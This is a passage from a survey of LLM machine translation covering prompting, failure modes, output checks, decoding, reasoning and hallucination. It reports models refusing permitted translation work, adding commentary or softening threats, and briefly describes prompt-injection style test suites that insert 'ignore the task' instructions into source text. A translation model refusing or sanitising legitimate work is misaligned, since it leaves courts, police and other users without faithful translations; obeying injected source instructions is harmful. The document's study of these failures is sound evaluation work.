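> Translate everything between the two markers, including any questions or instructions. Output only the German translation.

The second sentence of the prompt is the part with the strongest evidence. *Prompting LLMs* (2025) found the same effect as *TransClean* when the researchers added "output translation only". Wu and colleagues forbid extra text twice, in the opening instructions and again next to the source.

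A model may fail to translate source text that looks like part of the prompt, a problem Zhang and colleagues called the prompt trap. One of their sources contained the words "Translate from English to Chinese:", and GLM-130B copied them instead of translating them. A model can also mistake the instruction for source text. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) records a Lithuanian output that contained translations of both the instruction and the sentence. Markers make the boundary between instruction and source clear, but they don't guarantee that the model will respect it, and someone who controls the source can exploit the confusion. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) built a WMT test suite that places an instruction to ignore the task before each question.

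The text comes last, between the markers. Wu and colleagues also end their prompt with the name of the target language and a colon. The 2024 study of example selection suggests that this ending makes the model more likely to continue in that language.

### When the model does something else

A police file might contain the German message *Soll ich dein Auto anzünden?* ("Shall I set fire to your car?"). An LLM asked to translate it into English could fail in at least five ways.

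| Failure | Possible output | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | Sure! Here is the translation: "Shall I set fire to your car?" | A search for stock phrases, or a comparison of lengths |
| Answer | No. Setting fire to a car is a crime. | Quality estimation, or a second LLM that compares output and source |
| Refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | Similarity to known refusals |
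| Wrong language | Soll ich dein Auto anzünden? | A language identifier |
| Softening | Shall I do something to your car? | A bilingual reader, or a second LLM |

A dedicated model is unlikely to produce the first three, because its training data hardly ever pair a sentence with a comment, an answer or a refusal, while an LLM's training data contain many examples of each. During instruction tuning, an LLM learns to answer questions, and it learns from conversations in which a good reply is often friendly and includes an explanation and alternatives. The question in the police file is in the same stream of tokens as the request to translate it, so the model can treat it as a question from the user.

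Safety training can also lead a model to refuse a translation, because it teaches the model to decline requests for help with harmful acts. The model has to recognise these requests from the words in the prompt, and a request to translate a threat contains the threat. If the police need an exact translation of it, their request can therefore resemble the ones the model has learned to decline.

Wrong-language output has several causes. LLMs are trained on far more English than any other language, and copying the source is a plausible way to continue a prompt that contains it. Qian and Scherrer found that the wrong language was mostly English or the source language.

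They also had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the faults in the outputs from the bare language labels. Explanations made up about 33%, alternative translations 15%, off-topic replies 12%, wordy introductions 9% and wrong-language output 7%. The shares are rough estimates, and a few verbose models, mainly Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, account for most of the explanations.

*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes what LLMs add to commercial translations. Some additions are explanations of the model's own output and some are risky inventions, but others are brief explanations that a human translator might also give foreign readers. A filter that removes every addition would also remove these helpful explanations.

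Threatening text is only one of the triggers for refusals. In examples from *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024), Claude 3.5 declined to translate offensive text and refused song lyrics on copyright grounds, offering a summary of the lyrics instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro replied that a segment consisting of a link had no text to translate. A human reader would agree, but a program translating a web page needs the link back unchanged. In other examples, models asked for more context instead of translating. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of English–Irish translation, dropped Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini after the pilot phase because both were wordy and often refused, even after several changes to the procedure.

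These cases are old, and developers adjust safety training with every release, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 refuse. Refusals were still enough of a concern for Vasileva to present a challenge set at WMT26 that covers them along with unwanted additions and hallucination. The programme on Machine Translate lists it as "I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That".

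I worry more about softened translations than refusals, because they look like normal translations. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) uses LLM judges to look for four faults in summaries and translations: refusals, added warnings, moral commentary, and sanitised output that omits or blurs explicit details. Its analysis relies mainly on the first two labels and sets the other two aside. A court knows it has to find a translator after a refusal, but it may not notice that a translation has made a threat vague.

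### Features that start a translation

A model that can translate may still fail to start translating. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

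The researchers gave the 2-billion-parameter version 98 English–Chinese translation prompts and recorded which features were active at the end of the source, at the name of the target language or at the end of the prompt. They found 1,004 features that were each active in at least 60% of the prompts. They then raised each one and measured the direction in which the model's activity changed. They kept the 45 features whose direction was almost the same as that of others in their layer.

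Switching off such features in layer 25 raised the share of unfaithful outputs by 48 percentage points. "Unfaithful" covers empty output, refusals and the wrong language as well as invented content. Doubling the strength of a single feature had the opposite effect:

| From English into | Unfaithful outputs, unchanged model | With one feature doubled | COMET, unchanged model | With one feature doubled |
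|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% | 54.4 | 55.6 |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% | 40.5 | 42.0 |

The researchers found the feature using only Chinese, yet it also worked for the other three languages, so it seems to carry a general signal to translate. But a model that starts translating may still translate poorly. In Arabic, unfaithful outputs fell by 13 percentage points, while COMET rose by only 1.5.

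The feature also made the model write more of the phrases it usually uses to introduce a translation. This suggests that writing "Here is the translation" may help keep a small model on the task. If so, forbidding the phrase could occasionally make the output worse, although the experiment did not test that.

Few users can adjust a model's internal features. As a more practical use of these features, the researchers propose fine-tuning a model on sentences that fail to activate them. They report that this reduces unfaithful output with less training data. The findings carried over to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but not to Llama models. A large commercial LLM may work differently from both.

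### Catching and repairing bad output

*TransClean* is also a benchmark for detecting and removing extra text. It contains 8,800 examples built from reference translations, a quarter of them left clean, and 1,100 real outputs with faults. The two LLMs in the table received only the output and an instruction to extract the translation. The line-based method splits the output at line breaks, keeps the line that CometKiwi scores highest, and strips labels such as "Translation:".

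| Method | Detection, built examples | Extraction, built examples | Detection, real outputs | Extraction, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best line by CometKiwi | 99.7% | 50.6% | 96.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 98.4% | 54.1% | 96.7% | 52.2% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 89.9% | 36.7% | 99.7% | 51.4% |
| Simple pattern search | 87.3% | none | 98.3% | none |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that detection is nearly solved but extraction is not. However, their detection figures for real outputs overstate how well the methods work. All of those outputs contain a fault, so a program that always reported one would score 100%. Aya is counted as detecting a fault whenever it changes the text, and it changed about 40% of clean translations. The pattern search did well partly because the researchers had used it to collect the candidates.

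The extraction figures may understate accuracy, since a single different comma counts as a failure. A more serious problem in practice is that the line-based method would keep only one line of a translation that has several paragraphs. When a check finds extra text, requesting the translation again with a stricter prompt is usually safer than cutting the output.

Refusals need a different check because a model may refuse in the target language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used LLMs to translate harmful requests into training data for a multilingual safety filter. Its search for English phrases missed a refusal in Swahili, so it now compares the meaning of each output with a bank of known refusals. Refusals score between 0.85 and 0.95 for similarity and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, which leaves a wide gap for the threshold. A correct translation of a source that says "I'm sorry,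 I can't help you" would trigger a false alarm, so it makes sense to run the same check on the source.

The developers also had a second LLM reject translations that softened the original request. This failed in Amharic, where the LLM rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful requests that manual review had found accurate. A check for softening is only useful in languages that the checking model handles well.

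In their commercial work, Vasileva and Sim found that their quality estimation models sometimes rated a translation "Good" when the correct label was only "Adequate".

*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* describes a complete system that combines these checks. A program looks for unusual length ratios, damaged HTML or JSON, repeated phrases, too little text in the target script and copied source text. It repairs mechanical faults and sends outputs with other faults to a small LLM to translate again. For English into simplified Chinese, the checks changed only 31 of 945 outputs. Lumen also extracts the text from HTML and JSON files, translates only that and puts it back, so the model can't translate a tag or drop a bracket.

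None of these checks would reliably catch an answer to the question in the police file. The answer is in the right language and has a normal length, so the only way to find the error is to compare its meaning with the source.

### An ignored instruction as a translation error

WMT (2026) attached instructions to each text in its 2026 general task and announced that it would treat failure to follow them as a translation error. The instructions cover formal or informal address, glossaries, file formats such as JSON and HTML, and style, for example keeping a post's stretched spelling and internet slang. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, told participants that annotators would see the same instructions as the systems. His examples in *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites* (Kocmi, 2026) include leaving hashtags untranslated and not reproducing errors in the source.

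WMT's stated reason is that modern LLM-based systems can follow such instructions. There is also a good practical reason, since an app can't load a JSON file with translated keys, however well the sentences read, and a bank can't send its customers a letter in slang. The instructions don't extend to rewriting the text. Kocmi said no when a participant asked whether a system might have to turn a film review into a ranked list.

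Kocmi expected systems that can't take instructions to compete easily, but Microsoft Translator's low scores in Tencent's comparison suggest otherwise. For that comparison, Tencent used an LLM judge, described in *Hy-MT3*, that also counts failure to follow instructions as a type of error.

Alibaba's Lumen team scored instruction following and translation quality separately on the WMT26 texts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated each output from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that received at least 4.

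| System | Instructions | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, reasoning | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 94.0 |
| Lumen, 14 billion parameters | 83.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, no reasoning | 78.4 | 85.3 |

The best systems fail on one instruction in six overall, but nearly all of Lumen's failures came from four of the 23 language pairs: English into Russian (60.6% passed), Czech (64.0%), Estonian (68.4%) and German (81.9%). Lumen passed at least 96% of the outputs in each of the other 19. The overall figure implies that the four pairs contain roughly half of all the texts.

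Lumen is unlikely to be worse at following instructions in German than in Ligurian, so the texts in those four pairs probably came with harder instructions. These texts may include the test suites that other researchers contribute to probe specific weaknesses. All participants had to translate the test suites, and WMT (2026) let their creators write their own prompts. The four leading scores are also within half a point of each other, which suggests that all the systems failed on much the same items. Some of those failures could be the judge's errors, because it received the instruction and the output but not the source. It could not check, for instance, whether a missing glossary term was needed.

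According to *In the Blind* (2026), the human ratings WMT released contain 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, and the error-type field is empty for every error. Annotators may have marked many cases where a system ignored instructions, but nobody can count these separately from mistranslations. This is a drawback of choosing ESA over MQM, which records error types.

### Losing the ability to follow instructions

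Fine-tuning an LLM on translations can improve its translations but make it worse at following instructions. Scholz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on a million Spanish–English examples, then tested whether it still followed instructions about formality, grammatical gender and length.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | COMET | General benchmarks | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
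| Before fine-tuning | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| With 2,400 instruction examples added | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with prompts worded differently from the test | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

The model gained 1 COMET point, but its instruction-following score fell by more than half. Its accuracy on formality fell to 56.1%. The test includes requests for both formal and informal translations, so a model that always used the same tone would score 50%.

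The likely reason is that the source alone determines the right answer in ordinary sentence pairs, so training on them never rewards a model for using the instruction. Scholz and colleagues suggest that elastic weight consolidation failed because fine-tuning on translation keeps changing the parameters that carry these controls but barely changes those behind general abilities, though they did not measure the changes directly.

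Adding examples of the controls to the training data worked only for the controls that the examples covered. A model trained on examples of grammatical gender did no better on formality. Almost all of the benefit disappeared when the test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts. The model had largely memorised the prompts, so the same request phrased another way would have had little effect.

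Lumen had a milder version of the problem. Its developers included instructions in the training data from the start, and 69.5% of its outputs then passed the check for following instructions, while 74.8% passed the check for translation quality. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only translation quality raised the quality pass rate by almost 15 percentage points but the instruction pass rate by only 7. To narrow the gap, the developers trained Lumen to imitate the next-token probabilities of a larger general LLM, which raised the instruction pass rate to 82.1%.

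A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore test whether every control that customers use still works when requests are worded differently from those in training. Users of a translation-tuned model should start with the exact prompt its developers recommend before trying to improve on it.

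## Searching for the best output

Decoding turns a model's token probabilities into a translation. The same model can produce a good or bad translation depending on the decoding method. Newer methods generate several complete translations and pick one, or have the model revise its first attempt.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Suppose a model is translating *Heute gehe ich in den Park*. For the first token, it gives "Today" a probability of 0.55, "I'm" 0.40 and "Now" 0.05. If the first token is "Today", the most probable next token is "I'm", at 0.40. If the first token is "I'm", the most probable next token is "going", at 0.90.

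Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It starts with "Today" and then "I'm", which together have a probability of 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial translations. With a beam of 2, it keeps both "Today" and "I'm", extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and again keeps the two most probable results. "I'm going" is now the most probable, at 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Greedy decoding would have missed this beginning because it had already dropped "I'm". The search usually stops when the most probable text in the beam ends with the end-of-output marker.

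Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so a second run may give a different translation. A setting called temperature ($T$) controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T=0.5$, "Today" rises from 55% to 65% and "Now" falls from 5% to 0.5%. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

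Beam search was the standard method for dedicated translation models. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that sampling is now more common for open-ended text from LLMs because it gives more varied results.

### Why wider beams made translations worse

A wider beam finds more probable translations, and in phrase-based systems these were usually better too. The last of the six challenges of 2017 was that this did not hold for neural systems. In tests on eight language pairs, quality rose as the beam widened, peaked, and then nearly always fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Wider beams did worse mainly because their translations were too short. Those systems were recurrent networks, but *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows the same rise and fall for an English–German transformer, whose BLEU score peaked at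 a beam width of 10.

To learn what a perfect search would find, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable output of an English–German transformer for each of 2,169 news sentences. There are too many possible outputs to check them all, but adding a token can only lower a translation's total probability. Their program could therefore abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

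| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the reference | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find the most probable output. Even with a beam size of 100, it failed to find that output for 53.6% of the sentences.

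If a good translation has ten words and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.006. An empty output needs only one token, the end marker. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.01 at the start, the empty output is more probable than the good translation, even though the end marker is an unlikely first token. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and for almost all those above 40 tokens the most probable output was empty.

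Length normalisation is the usual remedy. It divides the logarithm of the probability by a power of the length:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 to 1 as the usual range for $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the ten-word translation scores −0.51 (the logarithm of 0.6) and the empty output scores −4.6, so the translation now has the higher score.

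Length normalisation corrects the length, but it doesn't make the most probable output the best one. Stahlberg and Byrne ran the slower exact search that normalisation requires on 48% of the sentences. On those sentences, normalisation raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, while a beam search of width 10 without normalisation scored 37.0. In the 2017 tests, normalisation also improved the best score in five of the eight language pairs, but quality still fell once the beam became wide enough.

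### Would a perfect model have the same problem?

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a model that learned its training data perfectly could rate an empty translation as the most probable output. Probability is divided among the many good translations of a sentence, while there is only one way to write nothing. A ten-word sentence with four acceptable choices for each word has about a million good translations. If they are equally likely, each has a probability of about one in a million. If one in 100,000 training examples has an empty translation by mistake, a model that learned these frequencies perfectly would rate the empty output ten times as probable as any single good translation. Sampling from the same model would produce the empty output only about once in 100,000 attempts.

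Sampling has the opposite weakness. If a tenth of the words in the training texts have random spelling mistakes, a sampled text of 100 words will contain about ten misspelled words, while the most probable text will contain none, because the correct spelling is the most likely choice for each word.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Meta's LLM of early 2023, using 1,000 general instructions rather than translations. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. The figure was lower for two instruction-tuned versions, 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, as one would expect, since their tuning data always contained a full answer. Larger models and cleaner data have probably made the problem rarer since then, but the argument that many good answers share the probability applies to any model.

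### Beam search against sampling in Llama 2

In *Salute the Classic*, Pang and colleagues compared beam search with sampling on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned for German–English translation. Beam search with a beam size of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU and 83.9 COMET, while sampling at a temperature of 0.1 scored 39.2 and 83.5.

By the WMT25 estimates, neither gap is large enough to give confidence that human ratings would also differ. The comparison is also close to one between beam search and greedy decoding, because at a temperature of 0.1, "Today" in the example above would have a 96% chance of being the first word.

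For words that never occurred in the parallel training data, sampling was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for beam search. Pang and colleagues suggest that sampling explores more varied candidates. But sampling at such a low temperature produces little variety, and the group contained only 80 different words, so the difference may be due to chance.

The ranking is the same for other fine-tuned LLMs. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that a beam of 5 consistently beat sampling at a temperature of 0.7 for TowerInstruct-7B and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, though it was much slower. However, both methods rely on the model's own probabilities, which are an imperfect guide to quality. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025), a beam of 5 got lower COMET scores than drawing ten samples and keeping the best. Training the model to give better translations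 higher probabilities made beam search competitive.

### Picking the candidate that the others support

Minimum Bayes risk decoding looks for agreement among samples. For a set $C$ of $N$ candidates, it selects

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{h'\in C,\ h'\neq h}u(h,h'),$$

where $u$ measures the similarity of two translations. In practice $u$ is often a metric such as COMET, with the other candidates standing in for human references.

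The table compares three candidate translations of *Heute bin ich mit meiner Schwester in den Park gegangen*. Its simple similarity measure is twice the number of words two sentences share, divided by the total number of words in both.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | to B | to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Today I went to the park with my sister | – | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| B: Today I was in the park with my sister | 0.78 | – | 0.53 | 0.66 |
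| C: Today I went to the park | 0.80 | 0.53 | – | 0.67 |

A ranks first, and it is the correct translation. B does not convey the movement and C does not convey the sister, but each matches A on the rest. An empty output would rank last because it would have nothing in common with any of them.

The method fails when the candidates make the same mistake. If B were "I went to the park today", C would average 0.90 and A only 0.80, so the chosen translation would leave out the sister. Agreement may also favour safe wording. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) found that a pool of ten candidates gave the best BLEU score and a pool of three the best COMET score. The researchers suggest that a larger pool makes the method favour common phrases, although the COMET gain was only 0.002.

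### Quality estimation and LLM judges as selectors

Reranking by quality estimation scores each candidate against the source and keeps the one with the highest score. For 512 candidates, this takes 512 evaluations, compared with about 262,000 pairwise comparisons for minimum Bayes risk decoding. Reranking can also choose the one candidate that avoids an error all the others share, provided the estimator detects the error.

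*Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on WMT24 texts, using COMET-22 for similarity and CometKiwi-22 for quality estimation. It also tested a version that generates eight candidates at a time and stops once the best score has settled. The table shows ratings from a separate LLM judge, Google's Gemma 4, which deducts points for errors, so scores closer to zero are better.

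| Translation model | Minimum Bayes risk, 512 candidates | Quality estimation, 512 candidates | Quality estimation, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −7.82 | −7.91 | −8.10 |
| TranslateGemma 12B | −3.14 | −3.12 | −2.98 |
| Hy-MT2 30B | −1.79 | −2.37 | −2.03 |

The methods perform almost equally well for the first two models, but minimum Bayes risk decoding is clearly better for Hy-MT2, the best of the three. For that model, quality estimation also did better with fewer candidates. A larger pool may contain more translations that the estimator overrates, which would explain this result. The same effect inflates the scores of systems tuned on metrics. Stopping early also made the whole process eight to nine times faster. The WMT26 programme on Machine Translate lists another method, LAND, that adapts the number of candidates.

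A pairwise LLM judge reads two candidates together and picks the better one. For their WMT26 system, Wu and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam ran a tournament in which the judge compared every pair of candidates. A candidate gained a point for each win and lost a point for each defeat. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, because LLM judges can favour a translation because of its position.

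They tested this on texts from WMT25, each translated by eight different systems. The first two columns of figures show how often each selector picked the translation people rated highest, which a random choice would do about 12.5% of the time. The last two show Kendall's correlation with the human ranking, calculated as the share of translation pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

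| Selector | Best pick, Chinese | Best pick, Russian | Correlation, Chinese | Correlation, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2% | 36.0% | 22.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.7% | 36.0% | 20.8 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.7% | 29.5% | 16.7 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 32.5% | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 18.2% | 17.5% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 15.2% | 11.0% | 1.6 | 2.2 |

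In Russian, the judges were far better than the metrics. In Chinese, they produced better rankings overall, but their lead over MetricX at finding the best translation was too small to trust with 198 texts. WMT25's annotators agreed poorly with each other on Chinese, so no selector could have matched their scores closely.

Reversing the order of the translations changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict in 13.5% of the Chinese comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 51.4%. Without this check, an older judge would have made many of its choices based on position. Letting the judges reason first made little difference and sometimes hurt.

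Choosing the best draft was harder in the actual submission. The candidates were eight drafts each from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, and drafts by one model probably differ less than translations by different systems. Gemini also had to choose between its own best draft and GPT-5.4's, so any preference for its own style could affect the result. The procedure is expensive, requiring 16 drafts and 142 judgments per text, and the group reports no human evaluation of it.

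### Asking for a better version

After the first Amsterdam draft, each request contained the previous draft and asked the model to improve it, so the drafts were not independent. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had tested this approach in *Ladders in Chaos* with the prompt "Please translate again for a better version." They used WMT24 texts in six language pairs from English and compared the results with independent samples. The table gives COMET scores. In the last two columns, CometKiwi-XL picked the best of 30 drafts, and the improved drafts came from a version of the method that showed the model only its first and latest attempts.

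| Model | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Best of 30 improved drafts | Best of 30 independent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 83.8 |

Without a selector, most of the gain came from the second draft. After about five rounds, quality levelled off, and in some languages it fell. The models also began to repeat earlier drafts, though they did this less when the prompt contained fewer of them.

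Human annotators who compared Qwen3-32B's translations in five languages found the second draft better than the first in accuracy, fluency and style. When a selector chose from 30 drafts, the improved drafts were more fluent and had better style than the independent ones, but they were less accurate, which makes them a worse choice for a text like a medical leaflet. The researchers suspect that the source text loses influence as the model keeps rewriting its own output.

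The second draft may be better for a simpler reason than the model reflecting on its mistakes. To test this, the researchers cut documents into overlapping pairs of sentences, so that each sentence came first in one pair and second in another. Sentences got lower COMET scores in the first draft when they came first in the pair, but this difference almost disappeared in the second draft.

A model writes from left to right, so it translates the first sentence before it has written the second. When it writes a second draft, the prompt already contains a translation of the whole passage. This accounts for part of the improvement and suggests that a second draft should help most where wording depends on what comes later. It does not explain why a second draft would correct a misunderstood word, and revision hardly changed accuracy in Tan and colleagues' document experiments.

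### Does thinking before translating help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps greatly in mathematics and programming. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had four such models from 2025 translate WMT24 texts from English into nine languages, and scored the translations with XCOMET-XL.

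| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language. The exception was Claude's translation into Persian. DeepSeek-R1 lost 6.5 to 8.9 points in Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The other three models lost an average of 1.3 points or less.

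The reasoning didn't help, perhaps because the models rarely considered alternatives. They split the source into pieces and translated each one in order. Rajaee and colleagues counted "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs of a change of direction, and found 1.56 per text for Command A Reasoning and about 0.1 or fewer for the others. Two words are a crude measure, but the finding fits the scores, since drafting a translation in pieces adds little to writing it directly. Giving a model the reasoning of a stronger one helped DeepSeek-R1 but not Command A Reasoning.

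The researchers then taught Command A Reasoning a different procedure, in which it writes a full draft, corrects the meaning of the difficult sentences, improves their fluency and produces a final version. Fine-tuning on 28,000 examples raised its score from 77.3 to 82.0. Fine-tuning on the same translations without the reasoning gave 81.5, so nearly all of the improvement came from better training translations. The researchers had drawn the examples from 320,000 documents, and in more than 90% of those the extra steps brought no substantial gain.

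However, newer Qwen models scored higher with reasoning switched on in both Tencent's and the Lumen team's tests on WMT26 texts. This may be because the models are a year newer and the instructions attached to the texts give them something to check their drafts against. The scoring method may also matter, because these tests used LLM judges, whereas XCOMET-XL never receives the instructions and may give freer translations lower scores. None of these studies has human ratings of the same model with and without reasoning, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

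Reasoning may also suit some texts better than others. In *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that it helps with style, long documents and garbled input. Their evidence is a set of individual examples, mostly from DeepSeek-R1. Before translating a scientific abstract into Chinese, the model listed the technical terms and decided how to translate each. When they asked it to analyse the style of a Japanese haiku and then translate it, it usually produced something closer to a Chinese poem and lost the haiku's pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. When the prompt named the form, the model kept the pattern but filled out the lines with images that are not in the original, such as waves of stars.

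### Deciding how much to search

Someone running an open translation model can start with a beam of 3 to 5, which *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes as usually better than greedy decoding. Commercial LLM services seldom offer beam search, so their users can ask for a second draft and have a pairwise judge compare the two in both orders. More drafts are worth paying for only if a test on the user's own texts shows that they improve accuracy as well as fluency. The test should also compare the model with reasoning on and off, because a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

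## Invented content

A translation system can search many candidates and still choose a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. Dedicated neural translation models produced such hallucinations years before people began translating with LLMs. Older phrase-based systems could choose the wrong translation, but nearly every phrase they output came from a phrase-table entry for some words in the source. A neural decoder can output anything in its vocabulary, and its own earlier words sometimes influence the next one far more than the source does.

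### Loops and unrelated sentences

Early studies mostly provoked hallucinations by damaging the input or choosing unfamiliar texts. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) looked for them under ordinary conditions. They trained a German–English transformer on two thirds of a WMT collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. Automatic detectors picked out 3,415 suspicious translations, which professional translators labelled. About 60% of these were correct, and 294 were hallucinations.

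| Type | Cases | Meaning of the German source | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | 86 | If the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia. |
| Strongly detached | 90 | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Sweden's capital | The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm ... |
| Fully detached | 118 | Move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply, marvel | The staff were very friendly and helpful. |

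An oscillatory hallucination repeats words that the source does not repeat. A detached hallucination is fluent but has little or no connection with the source. The researchers did not count failed attempts at translation, such as a wrong name, as hallucinations.

The 294 cases are 0.02% of the 1.3 million sentences. The true share must be higher, because the translators read only suspicious outputs, but hallucinations were evidently rare in a language pair with plenty of data.

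### Bad pairs, memorised pairs and early mistakes

The simplest explanation for invented content is that the training data contain wrong translations. Programs collect much of the parallel data from the web and sometimes pair unrelated sentences. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, added 21,000 such pairs to 160,000 ordinary ones. They arranged the bad pairs in different patterns, trained a German–English model on each mixture, and read each model's translations of the same 21 German sentences.

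| Bad pairs added | Hallucinations in 21 sentences | BLEU on an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.7 |
| Every source and every translation different | 7 | 33.8 |
| Different sources sharing 21 translations | 9, including 8 copies of a training sentence | 33.3 |
| 21 sources with 1,000 translations each | 16 loops | 34.0 |

When many sources share a wrong translation, the model learns to produce it for unrelated sentences too. One of these models translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". When one source has 1,000 unrelated translations, no continuation is much better than another, which probably explains why the model produced common phrases and repeated them. The last row is an extreme test because its 21 sentences were the sources with the bad translations. BLEU barely changed in any row,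 so a standard evaluation would have missed the damage.

The sentence about friendly staff, a stock phrase from hotel reviews, fits the pattern that Raunak and colleagues' experiment predicts. A real model produced it 104 times in the data from the 2022 study, each time for an unrelated source. Vasileva and Sim, who found the repetitions, had suspected that the data were synthetic.

Back-translation, which uses machine translations as training data, can spread the problem. Raunak and colleagues had their damaged models translate a million English sentences into German, then ran an automatic check on the 10,000 least faithful translations from each model. The check flagged 7,280 as likely hallucinations for the model whose bad training data paired different sentences with the same translation, but only 12 for the model whose bad data consisted of 21 pairs repeated 1,000 times each.

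Raunak and colleagues also proposed that hallucinations can come from memorised training examples. They trained ten models on different random subsets of the data and counted a sentence pair as memorised if the models trained on it translated it much better than the others did. Then they put a common word in front of each source sentence and checked whether the new translation had almost no overlap with the original one. This happened to 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences and to 1 of 100 others.

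The size of the difference depends on how one measures memorisation. With exact matches instead of character overlap, the counts were 8 and 4. The most memorised sentences were also strange, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", whose translation in the training data was "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Such sentences may be fragile because they are strange, and the experiment can't separate the effect of strangeness from that of memorisation.

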